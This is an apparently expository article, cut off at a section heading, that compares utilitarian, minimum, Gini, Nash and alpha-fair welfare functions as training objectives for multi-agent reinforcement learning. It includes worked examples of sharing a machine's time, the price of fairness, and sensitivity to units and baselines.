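# The Gini index and Nash social welfare as objectives for learning agents: trading efficiency against equity

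## Three requirements on a welfare function for learning agents

A social welfare function combines the utilities of everyone in a group into a single number, which can be used to rank any two outcomes for the group. Economists use such functions to judge distributions of income, and Abram Bergson gave them their name in 1938. In the past decade, researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have adopted them as training objectives for systems whose actions affect several parties. Many of the functions they use are based on either the Gini index, a measure of inequality that Corrado Gini introduced in 1912, or the product of utilities, which John Nash derived from a theory of bargaining in 1950.

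*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) illustrates the problem with a game in which ten simulated pac-men hunt three stationary ghosts. When a pac-man eats a ghost, it earns one point and a new ghost appears elsewhere. The pac-man also becomes slightly larger and faster, so an early lead makes later ghosts easier to catch. When each pac-man learned to maximise its own points, the ten ate 791 ghosts in a 1,000-step episode, with the most successful eating 202 and the least successful 1. Training all ten to maximise the group's average, which is equivalent to maximising its total, gave 527 ghosts, with a high of 126 and a low of 2. A method that also penalised each pac-man's deviation from the average gave 830, with every pac-man eating between 79 and 94.

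In this game, the even division also happened to be the most productive one. In another of Jiang and Lu's tests, though, four agents shared a resource that only one could occupy at a time, and taking turns cut its use from 96% to 90%. A designer choosing between two such outcomes needs a rule, and needs to know what that rule commits her to.

### Agents, policies and returns

The standard model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) describes an agent that repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. For a pac-man, the state covers the positions and sizes of everything in the arena, though each pac-man sees only its nearest neighbours. The actions are moving in one of four directions or standing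 still, and the reward is 1 for each ghost.

The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each one. Its return is the reward it collects over an episode. Researchers commonly discount later rewards and average over chance, which gives the expected return

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Jiang and Lu set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.98, so a ghost eaten fifty steps from now counts about 0.36 times as much as one eaten now.

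If the designer knew all the probabilities and rewards in advance, she could compute the best policy outright. In reinforcement learning the agent has to find it from experience. One common way, the policy gradient, goes like this. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and a second network learns to predict the return from each state. After every action the agent adds the reward it received to the prediction for the new state (discounted by $\gamma$) and subtracts the prediction for the old one. The difference, called the advantage $A$, is positive when the action turned out better than expected. The agent then shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes such actions more probable:

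$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Over thousands of repetitions, an agent goes from wandering at random to playing competently. Only the reward drives this change, so if the reward doesn't depend on how the other agents fare, the agent will learn to treat them only as obstacles.

With one agent and one reward, the designer has no ethical choice to make. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the total and the minimum of all utilities are then equal. When several agents all receive the same reward, they agree on which outcomes are best, and the remaining difficulty is coordinating on one if there are several. The choice of welfare function starts to matter when returns differ between the parties.

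### Who learns, and on whose behalf

Let $J_1,\dots,J_n$ be the expected returns of the $n$ parties and $\phi$ the welfare function. The goal is to maximize $\phi(J_1,\dots,J_n)$, and three arrangements for doing so recur in the literature.

A single learner may serve several parties. In Weng's example, one controller runs the traffic lights at an intersection with eight lanes. Each lane counts as a party, so the controller receives eight rewards at every step instead of one.

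Several learners may instead act separately while training on one common objective. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021), each agent has its own policy and its own partial view of the environment, and adjusts its policy to raise the same $\phi$. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same setup. One designer writes the objective for all the agents, so they need no separate incentive to serve the group. However, an agent that sees only its own rewards cannot tell whether it is better or worse off than the others.

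In the remaining arrangement, each agent trains on its own return, and a planner sets taxes or other rules. The welfare function is the objective of the planner alone. The planner can influence the agents' policies only by changing the returns from their actions, and the agents keep learning while the planner learns.

All three arrangements rest on what Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, calls the welfarist postulate, which holds that only the list of utilities counts in comparing two outcomes. How the agents reached an outcome doesn't matter, so a pac-man that chased harder gets no credit for it. The arrangements also require utilities that can be compared between agents. Moulin treats this requirement as more or less convincing depending on the case, since distance from a fire station is easier to compare than taste in art. With learning agents, the designer writes the rewards and thereby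 sets how they compare, so an arbitrary choice of units can determine who gets what.

### Efficiency, impartiality and equity

Weng and Zimmer and colleagues impose the same three requirements from welfare economics on $\phi$. Let $u=(u_1,\dots,u_n)$ be the list of utilities.

**Efficiency** requires that $\phi(u)>\phi(u')$ whenever $u$ Pareto-dominates $u'$, meaning that $u_i\ge u'_i$ for every agent and $u_i>u'_i$ for at least one. With two agents, (3, 5) must rank above (3, 3), even though it is less equal, because one agent gains and the other loses nothing. Zimmer and colleagues defend the requirement by noting that without it one could rate zero for everyone as highly as 100 for everyone. It also guarantees that any outcome that maximises $\phi$ is Pareto optimal, since a feasible outcome that dominated it would have a higher $\phi$. But efficiency alone does little to narrow the choice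 of outcome. When agents divide a fixed stock of something they all want, every division that uses it up is Pareto optimal, including the one in which a single agent takes everything.

**Impartiality.** Swapping the agents' names leaves welfare unchanged, so (2, 8) and (8, 2) have the same $\phi$. This is the principle of treating equals equally, and it is justified only if the agents are equals in the relevant respect, which Weng explicitly assumes. A designer would want to drop impartiality when one party, such as an ambulance lane at the intersection, has a stronger claim than another. Zimmer and colleagues leave that relaxation to future work.

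**Equity.** Welfare must rise when an amount $\varepsilon$ moves from a richer agent $j$ to a poorer agent $i$, where $0<\varepsilon<u_j-u_i$. For example, a transfer of 2 turns (2, 8) into (4, 6), which must rank higher because it has the same total and a smaller gap. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, called this the principle of transfers and cited Pigou's *Wealth and Welfare*, which is why it is now known as the Pigou-Dalton principle. Dalton added that a transfer has its greatest effect when it equals half the difference, here a transfer of 3, which gives (5, 5).

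Dalton wanted equity because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so inequality produces less welfare than the same income could. This argument needs a further step to apply to learning agents. Dalton was redistributing income, which people turn into welfare at a diminishing rate. A learning agent's return already stands in for its utility, and by that measure the two-hundredth ghost is worth as much as the first. Zimmer and colleagues supply this step by treating accumulated rewards as wealth. One can also keep the return as utility and value an even spread for its own sake. Both readings lead to the same formulas, but the first is a claim about what rewards do for the agents and the second is an ethical preference.

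The definition also has a weaker form. Moulin requires only that a transfer not lower welfare, and the plain total meets this condition. Weng, and Zimmer and colleagues, require a strict rise, which the total does not satisfy. The comparisons here depend on the strict form.

A function that meets all three requirements is strictly increasing, symmetric and strictly Schur-concave. Strict Schur-concavity means that every transfer of the kind just described raises the function's value. Any symmetric function that is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere, has this property, but some functions have it without being strictly concave.

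The requirements overlap slightly, because a continuous $\phi$ that satisfies equity in this form is also impartial. The formal condition on $\varepsilon$ allows a transfer that nearly swaps the two agents' places. From (2, 8), a transfer just short of 6 leads almost to (8, 2). By continuity, (8, 2) then ranks at least as high as (2, 8). The same argument starting from (8, 2) gives the opposite inequality, so the two rank equally.

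### The total and the minimum

The utilitarian sum $\sum_i u_i$ satisfies efficiency and impartiality. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that linear functions like it generally fail equity, so researchers turn to non-linear ones.

Minimum welfare is $\min_i u_i$, the utility of the worst-off agent. It fails efficiency, because (3, 3) and (3, 5) both score 3. It satisfies equity with two agents but not with three, since a transfer that turns (1, 2, 8) into (1, 4, 6) leaves the minimum at 1. The usual fix is leximin, which compares the worst-off agents first, then the next worst-off if those tie, and so on. Leximin meets all three requirements, but Weng remarks that it is severe. It ranks an outcome in which every agent has 1 above one in which a single agent has 0 and all the others have 100.

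### From the Gini index to Gini welfare

The Gini index is the average gap between two members of the group, divided by twice the mean $\bar u$:

$$G(u)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |u_i-u_j|}{2n^2\,\bar u}.$$

The Gini index of (2, 8) is 0.3. When one agent out of $n$ has everything, the index is $1-1/n$, so 0.5 for two agents and 0.9 for ten. Gini introduced it in the book *Variabilità e Mutabilità*, where *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012) identifies at least 13 formulations of it. In 1914 he introduced the concentration ratio used today. Dalton brought Gini's mean difference to the attention of English economists, found it fully sensitive to transfers, and reported its link to the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of total income against the cumulative share of the population. The area between that curve and the line of perfect equality is proportional to the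 index.

The Gini index is a poor objective by itself because it measures only inequality. Dalton saw that his principle of transfers could compare two distributions only when they had the same total and the same number of people, but learning agents change the total with every new policy. Minimising $G$ gives no reason to prefer (100, 100) to (1, 1), and it ranks (3, 5) below (3, 3), which violates efficiency. Similar measures have the same problem in practice. Jiang and Lu tracked the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Two versions of their method both reached 0.06 in the pac-man game, although one collected 830 ghosts and the other 251.

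Inequality measures also imply judgments about welfare that their formulas do not show. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, proved that two distributions with equal means can be ranked without choosing a particular welfare function only if their Lorenz curves do not cross. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the welfare function, so using the Gini index favors some welfare judgments over others.

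It is more honest to write the welfare function down. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classes the Gini coefficient among the measures that need a reformulation before they can serve as an objective, and gives it as the mean minus the mean times the index:

$$W_G(u)=\bar u-\bar u\,G(u)=\bar u\,(1-G(u)).$$

The economist Amartya Sen proposed this Gini welfare in the 1970s. Sorting the agents from poorest to richest as $u^\uparrow_1\le\dots\le u^\uparrow_n$ and expanding the double sum gives a simpler expression,

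$$W_G(u)=\sum_{k=1}^n \frac{2(n-k)+1}{n^2}\,u^\uparrow_k .$$

For two agents, the weights are 3/4 on the poorer and 1/4 on the richer, so (2, 8) has a Gini welfare of 3.5. This equals the mean times one minus the Gini index, 5 × (1 − 0.3).

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, is the origin of the broader family that keeps this form and frees the weights. Generalized Gini welfare is

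$$G_w(u)=\sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,u^\uparrow_k,\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0.$$

Each part of the definition ensures one requirement. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes efficiency to the positive weights. Sorting gives impartiality because it discards who receives which utility. Equity follows because transferring $\varepsilon$ from rank $l$ to a lower rank $k$ raises welfare by $(w_k-w_l)\varepsilon$, as long as nobody changes rank.

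The strict inequalities matter because a welfare function can fail equity or efficiency without them. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires only that the weights not increase, and allows them to be zero. This permits equal weights, which give the average and fail equity, and the weights (1, 0, …, 0), which give the minimum and fail efficiency. The strict inequalities still leave the designer a wide choice of weights. In their experiments, Zimmer and colleagues halve the weight at each rank, so with ten agents the poorest one's utility counts 512 times as much as the richest one's, compared with 19 times under Gini welfare.

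### Nash welfare and alpha-fairness

Nash welfare is the product $\prod_i u_i$, or its $n$-th root, the geometric mean $\big(\prod_i u_i\big)^{1/n}$. The two rank outcomes identically, but their sizes differ greatly: for (2, 8) the product is 16 and the geometric mean is 4. The product satisfies equity for a simple reason. A transfer changes it by

$$(u_i+\varepsilon)(u_j-\varepsilon)-u_iu_j=\varepsilon\,(u_j-u_i-\varepsilon),$$

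which is positive exactly when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) looked for the agreement that two rational people would reach, with each person's utility set to zero if they do not cooperate. He assumed that they would never settle for an outcome if another gave both of them more, that removing options they would not have chosen changes nothing, and that a symmetric situation leads to equal gains. The only solution that meets these assumptions is the outcome with the largest product of utilities. The proof rescales the utilities so that this outcome becomes (1, 1), which is allowed because Nash's utilities have no fixed unit. No available outcome can then have a sum above 2, since a lottery between it and (1, 1) could produce a larger product. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has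 (1, 1) as its only acceptable solution, and removing the added options does not change that solution.

In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a ball, a pen and other small goods. In his solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill had kept the ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4, with a larger sum (18 against 17) but a smaller product (56 against 60).

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the idea from two bargainers to a whole society. They assumed an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, and proved that only the Nash function meets their criteria of rationality. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) describes those criteria as avoiding comparisons of utility between persons. The product of utilities avoids them because doubling one agent's utility in every outcome doubles every product, so the ranking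 of outcomes stays the same. Doubling one agent's utility can change the ranking by total utility or by Gini welfare.

Nash welfare is independent of the units of each agent's utility, but it is sensitive to where zero is set. If one agent has zero utility, the product is zero whatever the others have, so efficiency holds only for strictly positive utilities. Negative returns make the product meaningless. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses an offset of 5 in its Nash welfare for games in which agents can end with nothing. Such offsets work, but their size affects how heavily the function penalizes poverty, and the function is no longer independent of units.

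Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum $\sum_i\log u_i$. Engineers who divide network capacity know the maximisation of this sum as proportional fairness, after work by Frank Kelly. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, generalised it while designing rules for how fast computers should send data over a shared network. Their definition is now called alpha-fairness, and with equal weights on all connections it amounts to maximising

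$$\phi_\alpha(u)=\sum_i\frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\neq1),\qquad \phi_1(u)=\sum_i\log u_i .$$

The parameter $\alpha>0$ sets the aversion to inequality. A small gain to agent $i$ adds welfare in proportion to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. If two agents have utilities 2 and 8, a small gain to the poorer one therefore counts twice as much as the same gain to the richer one when $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as much when it is 1, and sixteen times as much when it is 2. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the function approaches the utilitarian sum, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the solution approaches max-min fairness.

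The table shows the value of each function at (2, 8) and after each of three changes: swapping the agents' names, transferring 2 from the richer agent to the poorer, and giving the richer agent 1 more. A function that meets the three requirements stays the same after the swap and rises after the other two changes.

| Function | (2, 8) | Swap: (8, 2) | Transfer: (4, 6) | Gain: (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
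| Utilitarian sum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Sum with double weight on agent 1 | 12 | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Minimum welfare | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 minus the Gini index | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Gini welfare | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 3.75 |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.417 | −0.611 |

### Where the two families part

Gini welfare and Nash welfare both meet the three requirements, so these give no reason to prefer one over the other. Moulin adds a condition that Nash welfare meets and Gini welfare does not, called independence of unconcerned agents. If an agent's utility is the same in two outcomes, its level should not affect which outcome ranks higher. Together with continuity, indifference to a common change of units and the weak form of the transfer principle, this condition leaves a one-parameter family, which is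 alpha-fairness in another notation. The family runs from the utilitarian sum at one end, through Nash welfare, to leximin as the limit at the other.

Gini welfare breaks the condition. With three agents, its weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from poorest to richest. Suppose a decision affects only the first two agents, who can have (3, 8) or (4, 6). If the third agent has 0, Gini welfare is higher for the second option (18/9 against 17/9). If the third agent has 10, it is higher for the first (49/9 against 48/9). The third agent's wealth reverses the choice because it changes the other two agents' ranks, and therefore their weights. Nash welfare ranks the two options equal whatever the third agent has, since 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 are both 24.

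## Dividing one machine's time between two agents

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a machine for one hour. A earns 10 per hour of machine time and B earns 2. The designer knows both rates, so the agents have nothing to learn. She only has to choose the fraction $t$ of the hour that goes to A, which gives the utilities

$$u_A=10t,\qquad u_B=2(1-t).$$

As long as the machine is never idle, every split is Pareto optimal, because giving one agent more time leaves less for the other. The outcomes lie on a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 2), so A loses 5 for each 1 that B gains.

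### What each function selects

The utilitarian sum is $2+8t$, which is highest when A has the whole hour ($t=1$), so the outcome is (10, 0). Minimum welfare is highest where the two utilities are equal, at $t=1/6$. A gets ten minutes, B gets fifty, and each earns 1.67. Nash welfare is the product $20\,t(1-t)$, which is highest at $t=1/2$, so each agent gets thirty minutes and the outcome is (5, 1). The two rates affect the product only through the constant 20, which doesn't change the value of $t$ that maximizes it.

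The original definition of proportional fairness, which *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) restates, also leads to (5, 1). An outcome is proportionally fair if, for a move to any feasible alternative, the percentage changes in the agents' utilities add up to zero or less. Moving from (5, 1) to (10, 0) raises A's utility by 100% and lowers B's by 100%. Moving to equal utilities lowers A's by 67% and raises B's by 67%. The changes cancel for every other split as well. Moving from (8, 0.4) to (5, 1) lowers A's utility by 37.5% and raises B's by 150%, so (8, 0.4) is not proportionally fair.

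Alpha-fairness covers the ground between these outcomes. Setting the derivative of $\phi_\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\frac{t}{1-t}=5^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha},$$

so A's share falls smoothly from the whole hour towards ten minutes as $\alpha$ rises.

| Function | A's minutes | Utilities (A, B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 60 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Gini welfare | 60 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 0.5 | 50 | (8.33, 0.33) | 8.67 |
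| Nash welfare | 30 | (5, 1) | 6 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 18.5 | (3.09, 1.38) | 4.47 |
| Minimum welfare | 10 | (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 |

### From the Gini index to a set of weights

Gini welfare leaves B with nothing even though it is built on a measure of inequality. As the split becomes more even, the Gini index falls from 0.5 at (10, 0) to 0.33 at (5, 1) and 0 at (1.67, 1.67), but the mean also falls, from 5 to 3 to 1.67. Multiplying the mean by one minus the index gives 2.5, 2 and 1.67, so here the loss of output outweighs the gain in equality. With two agents the index cannot exceed 0.5, which is why the tax planner discussed later uses a rescaled version.

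Minimising the index alone would be no better. If the machine runs for A for one second and for B for five, then stands idle for the rest of the hour, each agent earns about 0.003 and the index is 0, the same as when both earn 1.67. If the machine never runs, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which by the usual convention also counts as perfect equality.

The trade-off between mean and index is easier to see in the sorted form of Gini welfare. To derive its weights, let $i=1$ be the poorest of the $n$ agents and consider the sum of all gaps $|u_i-u_j|$ in the formula for the index. Each pair occurs twice. Within the pairs, agent $i$'s utility counts positively against the $i-1$ agents below it and negatively against the $n-i$ agents above it, so

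$$\sum_i\sum_j|u_i-u_j| = 2\sum_{i=1}^n (2i-n-1)\,u^\uparrow_i .$$

Dividing by $2n^2$ gives the mean times the index. Subtracting that from the mean, which is $\sum_i n\,u^\uparrow_i/n^2$, leaves

$$\bar u\,(1-G)=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{n-(2i-n-1)}{n^2}\,u^\uparrow_i=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{2(n-i)+1}{n^2}\,u^\uparrow_i .$$

The richest agent has weight $1/n^2$, the next richest $3/n^2$, and so on up to $(2n-1)/n^2$ for the poorest. The weights add up to 1.

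With these weights, Gini welfare is the average of the smaller utility when two agents are drawn at random with replacement. At (10, 0) there are four equally likely draws, and only the one that picks A twice gives anything, so the average is 10/4 = 2.5. At (5, 1) the four draws give 5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 2. Gini welfare is therefore milder than minimum welfare, because it takes the minimum of a random pair instead of the whole group, and a rich agent can still raise it a good deal by being drawn twice.

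### The jump from monopoly to equality

With two agents, Gini welfare gives the poorer agent a weight of 3/4 and the richer one 1/4, so a unit for the poorer agent counts three times as much. Each unit B gains on the machine means five fewer for A, which is more than the threefold weighting can offset, so Gini welfare favours A.

The same comparison works for any weights $w_1>w_2>0$. Whenever A is the richer agent, generalized Gini welfare is

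$$w_1\cdot 2(1-t)+w_2\cdot 10t = 2w_1+(10w_2-2w_1)\,t .$$

If $w_1/w_2$ is below 5, the slope is positive and the best split gives A the whole hour. Above 5, the slope is negative, so A's time should shrink until the two agents are equal, but no further, because A would then be the poorer agent and carry the larger weight. At exactly 5, every split that gives A between ten and sixty minutes is equally good. A designer who raised the ratio gradually from 1 would see no change until the ratio passed 5, when B's time would jump from zero to fifty minutes. The weights that Zimmer and colleagues used halve at each rank, so the ratio for two agents is 2 and A would get the whole hour.

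*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* defines generalized Gini welfare as the smallest weighted sum obtained by assigning the weights to the agents in every possible order. With two agents there are two orders, and each gives a straight line in $t$. With Gini welfare's weights, the lines are $0.5+7t$ and $1.5+t$, which cross at $t=1/6$. Gini welfare is the lower of the two lines at each $t$, so it rises steeply up to the crossing and gently afterwards. A function made of straight pieces can only peak at the end of a piece or along a flat piece, and here the ends are the two monopolies and the point of equality.

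Fixed weights could not make a shared hour the only best choice. If B's utility always counted $k$ times as much as A's, A would get the whole hour for $k$ below 5, B would get it for $k$ above 5, and every split would tie at $k=5$. This matters for methods that search through fixed weighted sums. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for concave piecewise-linear welfare functions, the fair policies belong to the set that is optimal for some fixed weights. Equality on the machine belongs to that set only because of the tie at $k=5$, and it becomes the single best split because the welfare function sorts the utilities before weighting them.

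Jumps like this happen only when the frontier is straight. If returns diminish, so that A earns $10\sqrt t$ and B earns $2\sqrt{1-t}$, Gini welfare peaks with A on the machine for 44 minutes, at utilities of (8.57, 1.03). The best split then moves gradually as the weights change, and the utilities become equal only when the ratio of the weights reaches 25. Learning agents often face straight frontiers, though, because a policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose between two other policies has expected returns on the straight line between theirs.

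### When one agent becomes more productive

The jump can also come from a change in the agents themselves. If A earned 5 per hour instead of 10, giving B one more unit would take 2.5 units from A. That is below Gini welfare's ratio of 3, so both agents would get 1.43. As A's rate rises towards 6, both utilities climb to 1.5. Just past 6, A gets the whole hour and B falls to zero, even though B's rate hasn't changed and the machine has become more valuable.

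Nash welfare never has this effect on the machine, since each agent keeps its half hour whatever the rates, but it can have a similar effect elsewhere. In one of Moulin's examples, Jones and Smith each turn two goods into utility, in different proportions. With 12 units of each good, both end up with 8 under any inequality-averse welfare function. Another 12 units of the second good then arrive, and the efficient outcomes now lie on a straight line, much like the machine's. The utilitarian sum gives (24, 0) and Nash welfare gives (12, 6), so under Nash welfare Smith loses 2 because the group has more to share. Maximizing minimum welfare still gives (8, 8) and leaves the extra units unused.

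Becoming more productive can also leave an agent worse off. In another of Moulin's examples, two people each divide 20 hours between growing corn and resting, and a person's utility is the smaller of the two amounts, corn and leisure. If both grow one unit per hour, both reach a utility of 10. Suppose the first person's productivity doubles. Maximizing the utilitarian sum then requires him to work 13.3 hours, up from 10, and cuts his utility to 6.7, while the other person stops working and reaches 20. Under Nash welfare, he stays at 10 and the other person reaches 15. Maximizing the minimum utility gives each of them 12. Moulin calls the first two results slavery of the talented. An agent that could choose how skilled to become would have little reason to improve under the utilitarian sum or Nash welfare.

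### Changing the units of one agent's output

Measuring B's output in units ten times smaller raises its earnings to 20 per hour without changing the machine or what the agents do with it. Nash welfare becomes $200\,t(1-t)$ and still peaks at half an hour each. Maximizing the utilitarian sum now gives the whole hour to B instead of A, with utilities (0, 20). Maximizing Gini welfare now equalizes the utilities at 6.67 each, with forty minutes for A and twenty for B. B's 6.67 is 0.67 in the old units, so the two agents are equal only by the new measure.

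Only the relative units matter. Multiplying both agents' utilities by the same number changes no choice under any of the functions discussed here.

An agent that reports its own rate could exploit a welfare function's sensitivity to units. Moulin shows that an agent can gain by overstating its utility under the utilitarian sum and by understating it under minimum welfare. Under the utilitarian sum, B would get the whole hour by claiming any rate above 10. Under minimum welfare, claiming 1 per hour instead of 2 would raise B's time from 50 minutes to almost 55. Gini welfare is the easiest to exploit, since doubling the claim to 4 takes B from nothing to 43 minutes, and a claim above 30 gets it the whole hour. Under Nash welfare, B gets 30 minutes whatever rate it claims.

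This immunity has a drawback. If A earned 1,000 per hour, Nash welfare would still give B half the time, and A would lose 500 so that B could gain 1. Whether that is sensible depends on what the utilities measure. Moulin compares cases in which each person benefits from only one of several options. When the options are radio stations in a shared workplace, Nash welfare gives each station time in proportion to its number of listeners, however strongly they feel, and Moulin finds this appealing because taste has no common scale. When the options are sinking boats and rescuers can reach only one, he thinks nobody would hesitate to choose the fullest, as the utilitarian sum recommends. Sharing the machine is more like the boat case if A's 10 and B's 2 are amounts of the same product, and more like the radio case if they are points that a designer made up for two different tasks.

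### The price of fairness

On the original figures, Nash welfare gives up 4 of the 10 units that the machine could have produced. In 2011 Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis named this kind of loss the price of fairness. It is the share of the largest possible total that the group forgoes by choosing a fair outcome:

$$\text{price of fairness}=1-\frac{\sum_i u_i^{\text{fair}}}{\sum_i u_i^{*}},$$

where $u^*$ is the outcome with the largest total. For the machine, it is 40% under Nash welfare and 67% under minimum welfare.

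They also worked out upper limits on the loss that hold for any convex set of outcomes, using only the number of agents and the most that each agent could get. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* improves these limits until some problem reaches them exactly. When all the agents have the same maximum, the proportionally fair outcome, which is also the Nash outcome, costs at most 6.7% of the total with two agents. The earlier limit was 8.6%. With more agents the limit grows, and when $n$ is a square number it is

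$$1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n},$$

so 25% for four agents, 44% for nine and 81% for a hundred.

When four agents share the machine, the loss in total earnings reaches 25%. Each agent can earn at most 1. Two of them need half an hour on the machine to earn it, and the other two need the full hour. The largest total is 2, from giving the two fast agents half an hour each. Nash welfare gives all four a quarter of an hour, so the fast agents earn 0.5 each, the slow ones earn 0.25 each, and the total is 1.5.

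The loss of 40% on the original machine is far above 6.7% because A's maximum is 10 and B's is 2. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also covers unequal maxima. For two agents with maxima $L_1$ and $L_2$, where the larger is at least about 1.62 times the smaller, its limit simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{L_2}{L_1}\Big).$$

With maxima of 10 and 2, the limit is exactly 40%, so no two-agent problem with those maxima loses a larger share of the total than the machine example does. The limit approaches 50% as the ratio of the larger maximum to the smaller grows. With $n$ agents, the loss is largest when one agent could earn a great deal and the rest almost nothing, and it can come close to $1-1/n$, or 90% for ten agents.

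The size of the loss depends on the units as much as the utilitarian choice does. If each agent's output is measured as a fraction of its own maximum, every split of the hour has a total of 1 and Nash welfare loses nothing. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* allows this rescaling when utilities merely represent preferences, but not when they have a value of their own, as with the years of life that kidney patients gain from transplants or the hours of delay that airlines suffer. A price of fairness of 40% is informative in such cases, but for made-up reward points it mostly reflects how the designer chose them.

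The same work also gives limits for max-min fairness, which is easy to confuse with minimum welfare. Max-min fairness divides each agent's utility by the maximum that agent could reach, then maximises the smallest of these fractions. On the machine, it gives (5, 1), the same as Nash welfare. Minimum welfare compares the raw utilities and gives (1.67, 1.67).

In return for this loss, Nash welfare gives each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of the most it could have had. Moulin shows that this holds when the possible outcomes form a convex set and each agent's worst outcome counts as zero. On the machine, both agents get exactly half of their maximum, which is what each would get on average if a coin toss decided who had the whole hour. Maximizing the utilitarian sum or Gini welfare does not guarantee B this share.

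### Moving the zero

Suppose that each agent already has 2 before the machine is switched on. Gini welfare rises by 2 for every split, because its weights add up to 1, and A still gets the whole hour. Nash welfare becomes

$$(2+10t)(4-2t),$$

which peaks at $t=0.9$, so A's time rises from 30 minutes to 54. B is no longer at risk of ending up with nothing. Half an hour on the machine would now raise B's utility only from 2 to 3, whereas it would raise A's from 2 to 7.

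If both agents start with an amount $c$, the best share for A under Nash welfare is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{c}{5}$, until it reaches the full hour at $c=2.5$. Each extra unit of starting wealth gives A another twelve minutes. If both agents have to pay a fee instead, $c$ is negative and A's time shrinks, approaching the ten minutes of minimum welfare as the fee nears 1.67. Shifting the zero point of the rewards can therefore move the Nash solution from nearly equal rewards to giving A the whole hour. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* used an offset of 5 to keep its product positive. That offset would give A the whole hour here, though the rewards in the paper's games were on a different scale.

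A designer who uses Nash welfare therefore has to decide what zero stands for. Nash's bargaining solution, in Moulin's general form, multiplies the agents' gains over a baseline $u^0$, giving $\prod_i(u_i-u^0_i)$. If the baseline for both agents is the 2 they already have, the gains are again 10t and 2(1 − t), and the hour is split in half. Nakamura and Kaneko's origin, a state that is among the worst for everybody, plays a similar role. For the machine, an idle hour is a natural baseline, but in other problems the choice is less obvious. Moulin considers where to put a public facility in a town when each resident's disutility is the distance to it. He describes two reasonable ways to set the zero, and maximizing Nash welfare leads to a different site under each.

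The utilitarian sum is the only function of this kind whose choice is unaffected when agents' starting points change by different amounts. Gini welfare's choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if everyone's starting point changes equally. On the original machine, A gets the hour regardless. Once B earns 20, however, Gini welfare equalises the agents' totals by giving A 40 minutes, which drops to 30 if A alone starts with 5.

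Because a single zero makes the whole product zero, Nash welfare scores A's monopoly at (10, 0) the same as an idle machine. It also can't distinguish between the options when the machine cannot change hands during the hour, because one agent always ends up with nothing. If the hour is split into five twelve-minute slots, the highest product is 4.8, at both (6, 0.8) and (4, 1.2), where the agents' shares differ by only one slot. With three agents and two slots, however, every outcome again scores zero. A common fix is to give something to as many agents as possible first, then maximise the product of only those agents' utilities. Alpha-fairness with $\alpha$ below 1 avoids the problem because its terms stay finite at zero.

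When utilities are negative, maximizing their product can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose each agent must pay a fee of 3 whether or not it uses the machine. If the machine stands idle, the utilities are (−3, −3) and their product is 9. If A works for the whole hour, they are (7, −3) and the product is −21. Leaving the machine off gives the largest product because two negative utilities multiply to a positive number. Taking logarithms exposes the problem, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

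Gini welfare still works as a sorted sum and ranks the outcomes sensibly, giving −0.5 for (7, −3) and −3 for the idle machine. The Gini index, however, is 1.25 for (7, −3), above its supposed maximum, and with a fee of 5 it is undefined because the mean of (5, −5) is zero. An objective that computes the index separately can therefore fail on returns that the sorted sum handles. Such returns are common with learning agents, which often collect penalties early in training. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* avoids the problem by assuming that every feasible policy produces utilities for which the chosen function is defined.

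### Agents who do not use the machine

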